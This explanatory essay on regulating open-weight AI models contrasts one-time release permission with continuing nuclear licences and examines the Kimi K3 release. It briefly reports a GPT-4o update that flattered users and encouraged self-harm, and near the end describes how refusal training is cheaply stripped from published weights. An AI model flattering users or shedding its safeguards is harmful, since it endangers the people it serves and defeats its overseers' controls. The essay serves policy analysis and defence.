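# One-time release permission and continuing licence oversight for AI models that cannot be recalled

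## Two kinds of permission and the argument for a single decision before release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass copies on. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer chooses, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API). Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to hosted models.

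Some lawmakers and researchers want to require developers of the most capable models to obtain official permission first. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) discusses an early American proposal, a framework in which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for licensing advanced models. A licence usually gives an authority continuing power. A nuclear regulator, for example, can change or revoke a plant's licence for as long as the plant runs. This kind of oversight seems impossible once a model's weights are published, since anyone may already hold a copy. The argument is that regulation of open-weight models therefore has to rest on one decision before release.

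### What is in the file

When training begins, the weights are random values and the model can do nothing useful. The developer then runs vast amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights until the model can, in Smith's examples, help write software or pass the bar exam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads the trained weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for the computing power to run them.

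People often call such models "open source", usually loosely. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, so an outsider could not rebuild the model from scratch, but they don't need to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model. With the weights, an outsider can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

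The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven degrees of openness, starting with models that no outsider can use. The next three are models available only inside an application (Midjourney v7), models that customers' own software can call (Claude 4), and models that customers can also fine-tune through the developer's interface (GPT-5). These are followed by models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, and then by releases that add data and code. The step that matters for a regulator is making the weights available for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the same point.

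### What a host can still do

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the host controls, which gives the host most of its powers after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these powers: a host can monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and discontinue the model.

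Some of these powers depend on tools that are not part of the model. Developers often place filters around a hosted model to block dangerous requests and replies. A developer can publish the filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run their own copies can trivially switch them off. A host can also ask customers for identification before serving them, but people can run published weights without going through a host.

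When a host fixes a fault in its model, all its customers get the fixed version. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it can't guarantee that they will.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way. That model is open-weight, and it had more than three million downloads a month from the Hugging Face platform when Casper and colleagues wrote.

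A government can also use a host's powers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

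A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps some control. Toh and Jain say that it loses its powers only with respect to each downloaded copy. If the developer also runs the model on its own servers, it can still monitor, restrict or close that service, but it cannot control anyone who runs the file elsewhere.

### One-time permission and continuing licence

A one-time permission is an approval given in advance, after which the authority has no power over the thing approved. For example, a council can refuse a permit to demolish a house, or require an asbestos survey first, but suspending the permit after the demolition would have no effect.

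The holder of a continuing licence must meet conditions and is subject to inspection, and the authority can amend, suspend or revoke the licence. A driver passes a test once, but the state can take the licence away years later. In the essay *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), the founder of the Drupal software project, adds the example of bars, which need a licence and can lose it.

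Proposals for AI licensing include both kinds of permission. Smith describes a single licence that a developer would obtain before development begins and keep only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. He also describes a licence for deployment alone, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely. Under a third arrangement, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible duty after deployment. This is a natural condition for a continuing licence, and it assumes that the licence holder can see those inputs and outputs.

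(The word "licence" has another meaning in this field, which causes some confusion. Publishers of software and of weights attach licence terms to them, and these are private conditions on users, with no official permission involved. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway.)

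Revocation is the legal withdrawal of a permission, while recall is the actual removal of a product or model from use. Either can happen without the other. A safety authority may withdraw its approval of an electric heater while thousands of the heaters stay plugged in, and a manufacturer may collect its heaters before any authority has acted. With a hosted model, revocation can readily lead to recall because the company that receives the order also runs the servers. With an open-weight model, a regulator could write a revocation clause into its approval and later invoke it. The publisher would then have to stop distributing the file, but the copies already on other people's machines would still run.

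### Two senses of "irreversible"

Most writers who call open-weight release irreversible mean that the release itself cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A regulator that permits a release therefore cannot effectively withdraw that permission, whatever its legal powers.

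"Irreversible" can also describe a harm that nobody can repair, such as a death or land that stays contaminated for generations. A reactor accident can do irreparable harm even though the regulator could have revoked the plant's licence at any time before it. The power to revoke the licence gave the regulator chances to prevent the accident but no way to undo it. Conversely, if a developer published the weights of a small model that writes mediocre poetry, nobody could recall them, even though the release would be harmless.

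Hosting a model does not rule out irreparable harm either, since the model might give an attacker decisive help before the host noticed. People worry most about a model that has both properties, one that makes mass killing easier and that no authority can take out of circulation. But the permanence of a release does not by itself show how bad its consequences will be. Judging that requires a separate claim about the model's capabilities and what people do with them.

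### The argument

Writers on open weights tend to offer the argument in pieces. Assembled, with "wrong approval" meaning permission for a release that does more harm than good, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can withdraw published weights.
2. A wrong approval therefore costs more than it would under a revocable licence.
3. Evidence that arrives after release comes too late to change the decision.
4. After release the regulator can compel nobody who controls the model.

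Conclusion: one decision before release must carry the whole burden of regulation.

Premise 2 uses Premise 1, a claim about files and copying, to make a claim about harm. Under a revocable licence, a mistaken approval does damage until the regulator notices and acts. If the regulator cannot act, the damage continues for as long as the model remains useful to the people misusing it. This argument compares two ways of permitting the same model, so it does not depend on any view about how dangerous open-weight models are in general.

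Premise 3 concerns timing. A continuing licence lets a regulator approve something on moderate evidence, watch what happens and correct the decision if necessary. Özcan and colleagues fear that watching won't help with open weights, because people may learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

Premise 4 is that a regulator cannot govern the people who hold the weights. This doesn't follow from premise 1, because a state can sometimes regulate the use of things it cannot recall. No state could gather up every car on its roads, but states still govern driving because they can find and punish drivers. Toh and Jain give the usual reason for premise 4, which is that another party can alter a downloaded model, build it into an autonomous system and redistribute the result without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. An order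 to the developer would then reach someone who no longer controls anything relevant, and the regulator may not know who does.

The argument concludes that only the release decision has any effect, so whatever a continuing licence would achieve over years through inspections, new conditions and the threat of suspension has to be achieved before publication or not at all. A regulator could accept every step of the argument and still approve most releases, if it thought the models harmless or the benefits large. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws only the weaker conclusion that everything done before release matters more because release is irreversible.

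### Who draws which conclusion

It is widely accepted that open release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a key fact about open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, take the same view. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The view is also shared beyond those who would like fewer open models. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which takes it too, is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

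There is less agreement about what should follow. Tse and colleagues advise developers to set lower capability thresholds for action on open-weight models than on hosted ones, and to concentrate on safeguards that take effect before release or keep working after it. Özcan and colleagues say developers should release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Toh and Jain go furthest. They would keep the weights of the most capable models off public download and have regulating bodies administer access to them.

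Others accept that release is irreversible but oppose general restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and in the same statement denied that his company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wants the results to settle whether open ones carry more risk. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but says open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

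Buytaert gives perhaps the clearest short statement of the argument, though he thinks it should rarely succeed. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. He would still allow publication by default. In his view, a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point.

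In the United States, a decision before release also raises a constitutional question, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government acts that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but they still class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still have lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them.

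## How a nuclear operating licence works over a plant's life

American nuclear plants run under continuing licences, which the argument for a single release decision uses as a contrast. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, approves a plant before it starts and keeps authority over it until the owner has decommissioned it. But the NRC settles some questions early and limits its own freedom to reopen them.

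### From application to first fuel

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two main routes to a licence. Under the older one, Part 50 of the agency's regulations, a company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it runs the plant. Every plant operating in 2020, when the NRC wrote the backgrounder, was licensed this way.

The company first submits a safety analysis report, which covers the design, the site and a range of hypothetical accidents. NRC staff check it against the regulations, considering matters such as earthquakes, the surrounding population and the applicant's technical qualifications. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application, and a three-member board holds a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit. When the company has a final design,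 it submits a second safety report, and the staff and the committee review the plant again. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one.

In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas. Kovaleski explains in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the company still needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. The NRC will therefore decide twice, and it will know much more about the plant the second time.

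The second decision is useful to the regulator but worries investors, because a company could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says this concern led to the second route, Part 52.

Since 1989, Part 52 has let the NRC grant a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, before the company builds. The application has to contain essentially the same information as one for an operating licence, so the company must settle the design much earlier. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company has to carry out, and the criteria for passing them. The NRC lets the plant start only after verifying that it meets those criteria. Members of the public can ask for a hearing shortly before the company loads fuel, but they have to show that the plant has failed, or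 will fail, one of the criteria. The hearing doesn't reopen the NRC's decision to approve the plant.

An applicant can also choose a standard design that the NRC has already certified. The NRC can change a certified design only on limited grounds, for example if the design did not meet the regulations in force when it was certified, or if the change is needed to protect the public adequately.

This early finality can also hinder builders. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a certified design, and the builders had to ask the NRC before departing from the parts fixed by the certification. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC now thinks some of those requests may not have been important to safety, and that more flexibility could reduce delays. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would make some of these changes easier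 for builders. It would also stop the NRC from using greater standardisation as a reason to change a certified design.

Nuclear regulators also have to choose between making decisions final early and leaving them open to later correction, even though they can access the plant at any time. They have moved towards early final decisions because changing a half-built reactor is expensive.

### The licence term and renewal

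The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) cites an NRC official who gives 40 years as both the maximum and the traditional term for a licence. Power Magazine reports that, according to the NRC, the Atomic Energy Act set the 40-year limit for antitrust and financial reasons, so it is a poor guide to how long a reactor stays safe.

A company that wants to keep operating applies for renewal under Part 54 of the regulations. Renewals usually last 20 years, though the law would allow 40, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes. Most American reactors have passed their fortieth year on renewed licences.

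A renewal review is narrower than the review for the original licence. The company has to show how it will manage the ageing of long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, the concrete and the cables, and the NRC looks at the environmental effects of further operation. The NRC relies on its everyday oversight to keep the rest of the plant within the rules, so it doesn't re-examine the whole plant. A regulator that watched plants less closely between renewals would have a weaker case for such a narrow review.

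### Rules and inspectors during operation

Every operating licence comes with technical specifications, a set of binding limits on how the company runs the plant. They cover quantities such as pressure and temperature and list the safety equipment that must be in working order. If a backup generator is out of service for longer than the specifications allow, the operators generally have to shut the reactor down without waiting for an order from the NRC. The company can't relax a specification without a licence amendment.

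Companies can make many other changes without asking the NRC. Before altering the plant or its procedures, a company checks whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. If it would, the company has to ask for permission first.

The company must also report its own failures. If it declares an emergency, it must notify the NRC within an hour. For less urgent events it has four or eight hours, depending on the type, and for many of them it must also send a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports, and other operators can use them to check their own plants for the same fault.

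The NRC inspects plants itself as well as using companies' reports. It typically stations two resident inspectors at each plant and sends specialists during the year (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). They check whether valves close, whether pumps can supply water, and whether the plant could withstand severe weather or an earthquake. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant for safety.

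Since 2000 the NRC has run most of this work through the Reactor Oversight Process. When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, the NRC rates the safety significance of the failure from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Companies also report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC grades with the same colours. A plant with only green results gets the standard programme of inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections and meetings with senior officials, and the NRC can order a plant that keeps getting worse to shut down.

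### Orders, and the shutdown of Peach Bottom

Under its regulations, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence for cause. It can also retake possession of nuclear material and order a plant to operate after revoking its licence. A company can contest an order at a hearing, but if safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to stop producing power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant the company had run since the 1970s. The NRC had received a report in late March that operators had been asleep in the control room. According to the order, control-room staff had slept or otherwise failed to pay attention over a period of at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and shift supervisors either knew or should have known.

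No accident had happened. The company kept its licence but could not run the reactors until it satisfied the NRC that it had dealt with the causes. It replaced senior managers and retrained its operators. The first reactor restarted in April 1989, two years after the order, and the second later that year.

No design review could have caught this, because the fault was in how people behaved at night more than a decade after the plant opened. The NRC could act on it only because it still had power over the licence. But the NRC had its own inspectors at the plant during those five months, and it still learned of the sleeping only through a tip.

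### When the NRC can impose new requirements

The operators at Peach Bottom were breaking existing rules. The case is harder when a company has followed every rule and the regulator then learns that the rules were too weak. The NRC calls a new requirement for an already approved plant a backfit. *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule or a new official interpretation of an old one.

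Before it imposes a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the cost. The agency considers, among other things, how much the change would reduce the risk of a radioactive release, what the equipment would cost, and what the company would lose while the plant was shut down. It also considers whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so create new risks.

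There are three exceptions. The NRC doesn't have to do this analysis if:

- the change brings a plant into line with its licence, the existing rules or the company's written commitments;
- the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public;
- the NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.

In the second case, the rule obliges the NRC to require the change. Cost can then affect only the choice between ways of reaching adequate protection. If the danger is urgent, the NRC can act first and write its justification later.

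Much therefore depends on the meaning of "adequate protection", which the backfit rule does not define numerically. The third exception lets the Commission raise the standard when it learns something new, without showing that the benefits exceed the costs. It must justify the cost of any improvement beyond that standard.

The backfit rule gives companies some assurance that the terms of their licence won't keep changing, which matters when they are investing in a plant meant to run for decades. The NRC still expects backfitting to happen and describes it as an inherent part of regulation.

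### The orders after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its cooling, and three reactor cores melted. The accident showed that the NRC had given too little weight in its assumptions to a single event disabling several reactors at one site.

On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to American plants. The first required all of them to have equipment and plans for keeping their fuel cool after an extreme natural event, even if every reactor on the site lost power. The second required plants with containment buildings similar to those at Fukushima to have reliable vents for relieving the pressure inside. The third required better instruments for measuring the water level in used-fuel pools. Most of the work was due by the end of 2016, and the plants kept running in the meantime.

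The NRC justified the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to weigh their cost. For the third, the Commission exempted itself from the backfit rule.

Agency staff also wanted the vents to have filters, so that a plant could release pressure in an accident without releasing as much radioactive material. The staff estimated that the benefits they could quantify didn't cover the cost, but they recommended the filters anyway, based on other considerations. In 2013 the Commission ordered stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 it dropped the plan for a rule on filtering.

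The NRC's orders after Fukushima applied to American plants, although the accident happened in another country under another regulator and many of the American plants had held licences for decades. With continuing authority, a regulator can change how a plant operates in response to evidence that nobody had at the initial review, however careful that review was. The backfit rule limits this, since the NRC can learn about a possible improvement and still decline to require it.

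### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC let Davis-Besse, a badly damaged pressurised-water reactor in Ohio, keep running, although the agency had the authority and good reason to order a shutdown. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and let operators move the control rods. Early that year, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the circumference of some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out and cooling water would escape through the hole.

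In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown, planned for spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by 31 December, but they never issued it and instead agreed that the plant could run until 16 February 2002.

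In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity in the lid beside it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked out, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the water at that spot. The lining held, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

Rust-coloured particles, a warning sign of corrosion, had been clogging filters inside the containment building since 1999, and the company and the NRC had known for much longer that leaking boric acid corrodes steel. The NRC also saw Davis-Besse as a well-run plant, which gave it less reason to look closely. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the company and the industry had all failed to follow up on the lessons of earlier leaks.

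FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about the lid's condition and earlier inspections. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to spare the company financial harm.

This weakens the contrast between a nuclear licence and a one-time permission. The power to shut a plant down helps only if the regulator has accurate information and is willing to use that power, and the cost of a shutdown gives the regulator a reason to hesitate. A regulator that expects to be able to act later may also find it easier to delay.

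Still, the NRC had another chance to act. It gave the failure a red rating, kept the plant closed until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. FirstEnergy replaced the lid. The delay could have ended in a serious accident, and it was luck that it didn't, but the fault was in one building, where workers could find and repair it.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he accused the agency of guarding against the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide on keeping an existing reactor running. To enforce these deadlines, it directs the NRC to cap the hourly fees it collects from applicants.

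The changes the NRC had finalised by November 2026 mostly concern how companies get a licence. In March it adopted Part 53, a voluntary third route. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that this route relies more heavily on calculated accident probabilities. Another rule allows applicants to reuse data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy and Defense departments. The NRC insists that it will still do its own review, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics fear the rule could let applicants bypass independent civilian oversight.

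Contested licensing hearings will also have strict deadlines from 3 December 2026, and the new hearing tracks exclude enforcement cases, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC has also decided to stop sending every licence renewal to its advisory committee. That change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency first receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). None of these four changes removes the NRC's power to order a plant to shut down.

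For plants that already have licences, the July 2026 proposal would allow renewals to last 40 years instead of 20, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. A plant could then run from its fortieth year to its eightieth without another renewal review. The NRC defends the longer term by saying it believes its oversight experience confirms that companies find and fix ageing problems in time.

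A further package followed in September. Its aims include new requirements for reporting non-emergency events and a new way for the NRC to set requirements for existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The backfit rule already governs new requirements for existing plants, so the package's final wording could make it easier or harder for the NRC to act on what it learns.

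Longer licence terms make inspection more important, but the NRC is cutting it. In March 2026 Nilsen reported that an internal document proposed reducing annual inspection hours by 40 percent. Officials told her that the resident inspectors would stay. By May the Commission had "re-baselined" its main oversight and inspection programmes, according to *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*. Senator Capito welcomed the savings in staff and money but gave no figure for the reduction.

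The NRC is also handing over to the plants the mock commando attacks it has used to test their security since 1991. From 2028 the plants will run these exercises under NRC oversight, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the new arrangement to professional wrestling because the plants' own managers and staff would stage the exercises. The NRC replied that conflicts of interest would matter much less once the exercises became training and were no longer graded pass or fail.

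The NRC has fewer people to do the remaining work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior specialists.

Making both of these changes is risky, though each may be reasonable by itself. A regulator can hold fewer formal reviews if it watches plants closely, and it can watch a plant less closely if the plant has a good record. But a good record, which Davis-Besse also had, may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

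### Why a company obeys a shutdown order

The NRC's legal powers work partly because a reactor stays where the company built it. Inspectors can have an office at the plant and examine the same equipment year after year. The licence names the company responsible, which cannot transfer it without the NRC's consent. Control room operators also need individual licences.

Nuclear fuel is a controlled material that few suppliers can make, so a company that ignored an order would soon need more and have trouble getting it. The owner would face financial pressure long before that, because a plant that shuts down earns nothing from electricity while most of its costs continue. This gives the owner a strong reason to do what the NRC asks. The same financial pressure can make a regulator reluctant to act, as it did at Davis-Besse.

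Used fuel stays radioactive after a plant shuts down and has to be kept safe for a very long time, so the owner's duties continue through decommissioning. But the hazard is in a known place, and a known company is responsible for it.

A company that hosts an AI model resembles a plant operator in some of these ways, since it has servers, a reputation and customers to lose. A published model differs most clearly because anyone who has downloaded it can copy it, whereas a second reactor needs another site, fuel supply and application to the NRC. If visitors to Peach Bottom could have made working copies of the plant, the 1987 order would have shut down the original and left the copies running.

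## What cannot be taken back once weights are public

The argument for a single release decision assumes that nobody can withdraw published weights. This assumption covers existing copies, new downloads, modified versions, the ability to run the model, and the model's continued importance. Existing copies are permanent for practical purposes, but governments and companies can slow some of the rest, and a model's importance usually fades on its own as better models appear.

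### Kimi K3, from announcement to successor

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The weights consist of 2.8 trillion individual numbers, called parameters. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) called K3 one of the largest open-weight models ever released.

- 16 July: Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model. According to the National Law Review, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July.
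- 16 to 27 July: The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3's hacking abilities, as described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). With less than two days to go, 230 people were waiting for the release on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page.
- 27 July: Moonshot published the weights on the Hugging Face platform, together with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run its models, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports. Seven companies were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A complete third-party copy on Hugging Face carries the same date.
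- 28 July: Hyperstack, a cloud company, got K3 running on rented chips of an older type than the official instructions covered.
- 29 July: The software company Unsloth published compressed versions that need much less memory, according to Faizee, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*.
- 5 November: Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

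For eleven days K3 was an ordinary hosted model, and a regulator with authority over Moonshot could have stopped publication of its weights with one order. Two days after publication, a recall would have had to reach Hugging Face, several hosting companies, the makers of the compressed versions and an unknown number of people with private copies. Outside developers had also prepared for the release. The developers of vLLM, free software for running models, had described their K3 work a week before publication and had it ready on release day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

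### Copies, downloads and modified versions

K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on a single two-terabyte drive and download in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Nobody keeps a register of private copies, so even if every known holder agreed to delete the files, a regulator couldn't confirm that no copies remained.

New downloads are easier to slow down. If Hugging Face removed K3, many casual users would give up, and few people would want to distribute its 1.56 terabytes for free. But anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, so a determined user would probably still find one. How far a government can order hosting sites to remove models is a separate legal question.

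Moonshot has kept some legal control over companies that sell access to K3. Willison quotes a licence term that requires such a company to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. A large cloud company has reason to comply, but the term does little to stop someone who runs K3 privately and never intended to obey the licence.

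Modified versions add to the files that would have to be removed. An order to remove the original would not automatically cover a compressed or retrained version that someone else had uploaded under another name. Toh and Jain point out that each further round of changes makes it harder to tell who is responsible. There can be very many copies and modified versions. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

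Some modified versions work poorly. In tests by Unsloth, another group's compressed version of K3 predicted text far worse than Unsloth's own, although its file was slightly larger. Poor versions may disappear because few people want them, but a regulator can't assume that dangerous versions will also work poorly.

### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all of them would take about 1.4 terabytes, but some parts use more bits, which brings the total to 1.56 terabytes. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of specialised chips, with some room left for the computation.

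Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have about 2.3 terabytes. vLLM recommends a machine with eight B300s and warns that K3 barely fits. Eight of the earlier B200 chips have at most 1.54 terabytes, slightly less than K3's files alone, and vLLM gives sixteen B200s as the minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026).

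People can rent this equipment. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, at a total price of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Hyperstack rents out chips and was describing a single test, so others might have more trouble, but an ordinary company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford this price.

Compression lowers the barrier further. The smallest version described in Unsloth's *Kimi K3* takes up 594 gigabytes and needs 610 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth says it can run on a high-end Nvidia workstation, or on a Mac Studio connected to a second machine with 128 gigabytes. It loses considerable quality. Its first choice for the next piece of text matches the original model's about 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a larger, 861-gigabyte version. These figures measure agreement with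 the original, not how well a compressed version would handle a long or dangerous task.

For now, K3 is too large for most individuals to run themselves. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Other people can still pay a host to run K3, usually at $3 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $15 per million it produces. K3's size therefore preserves some control for as long as most people depend on hosts.

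That protection weakens as chips get cheaper and programmers find better methods. It also hardly applies to smaller models, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these run on a personal device. A regulator that approved a model because few people could run it would be relying on a condition it cannot maintain.

### How a model loses importance

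K3's successor appeared 101 days after K3's weights. People who can choose freely between them will probably take the better one, and the older model will slowly fall out of use. Download figures for Moonshot's earlier models weakly support this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* listing on Hugging Face gives 5.35 million downloads for a model from early 2026, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) gives 220,000 for one from the previous November. Both figures appear to be monthly, but they may come from different months, so the comparison is rough.

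How much this helps depends on the danger. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use newer models to find and fix many of the same flaws, which makes the old model less useful to attackers. But if a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the explanation still works after a better model comes out. The old model then makes less difference only because people can get the same help from its successor.

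Being unable to recall a model also creates a problem for a regulator that wants to become stricter. If the regulator approves one model and then blocks its successors, the approved model stays the best one available for longer, so its harms and benefits both last longer than they would under a permissive policy.

### How easily safeguards come off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals reduce harm while they last, but they are part of the weights, and people who have the weights can change them. A Financial Times test in May 2026 removed the safeguards on open models in minutes. Toh and Jain cite an earlier experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a much smaller model than K3, for less than $200 of computing.

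Refusals are so fragile because refusal training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. It teaches the model to decline certain questions, and an attacker only has to undo that training. Users can also damage refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues describe research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

Good results on safeguard tests can falsely reassure testers when a model's weights are public. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, appeared harder to manipulate with cleverly written prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. The agency added that people who run their own copies can get around the safeguards however robust they are.

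K3 may have had fewer effective safeguards to remove in the first place. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Ro Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, quoted the British and American assessment, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Decoder reports, however, that K3 was far behind the leading models at such operations.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

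A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full set of text and others on text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filter used a list of keywords to flag documents, then a small AI model to classify the flagged ones. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training.

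The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted much of this fine-tuning. It had typically undone earlier safeguards, which developers added at the end of training, within a few dozen steps.

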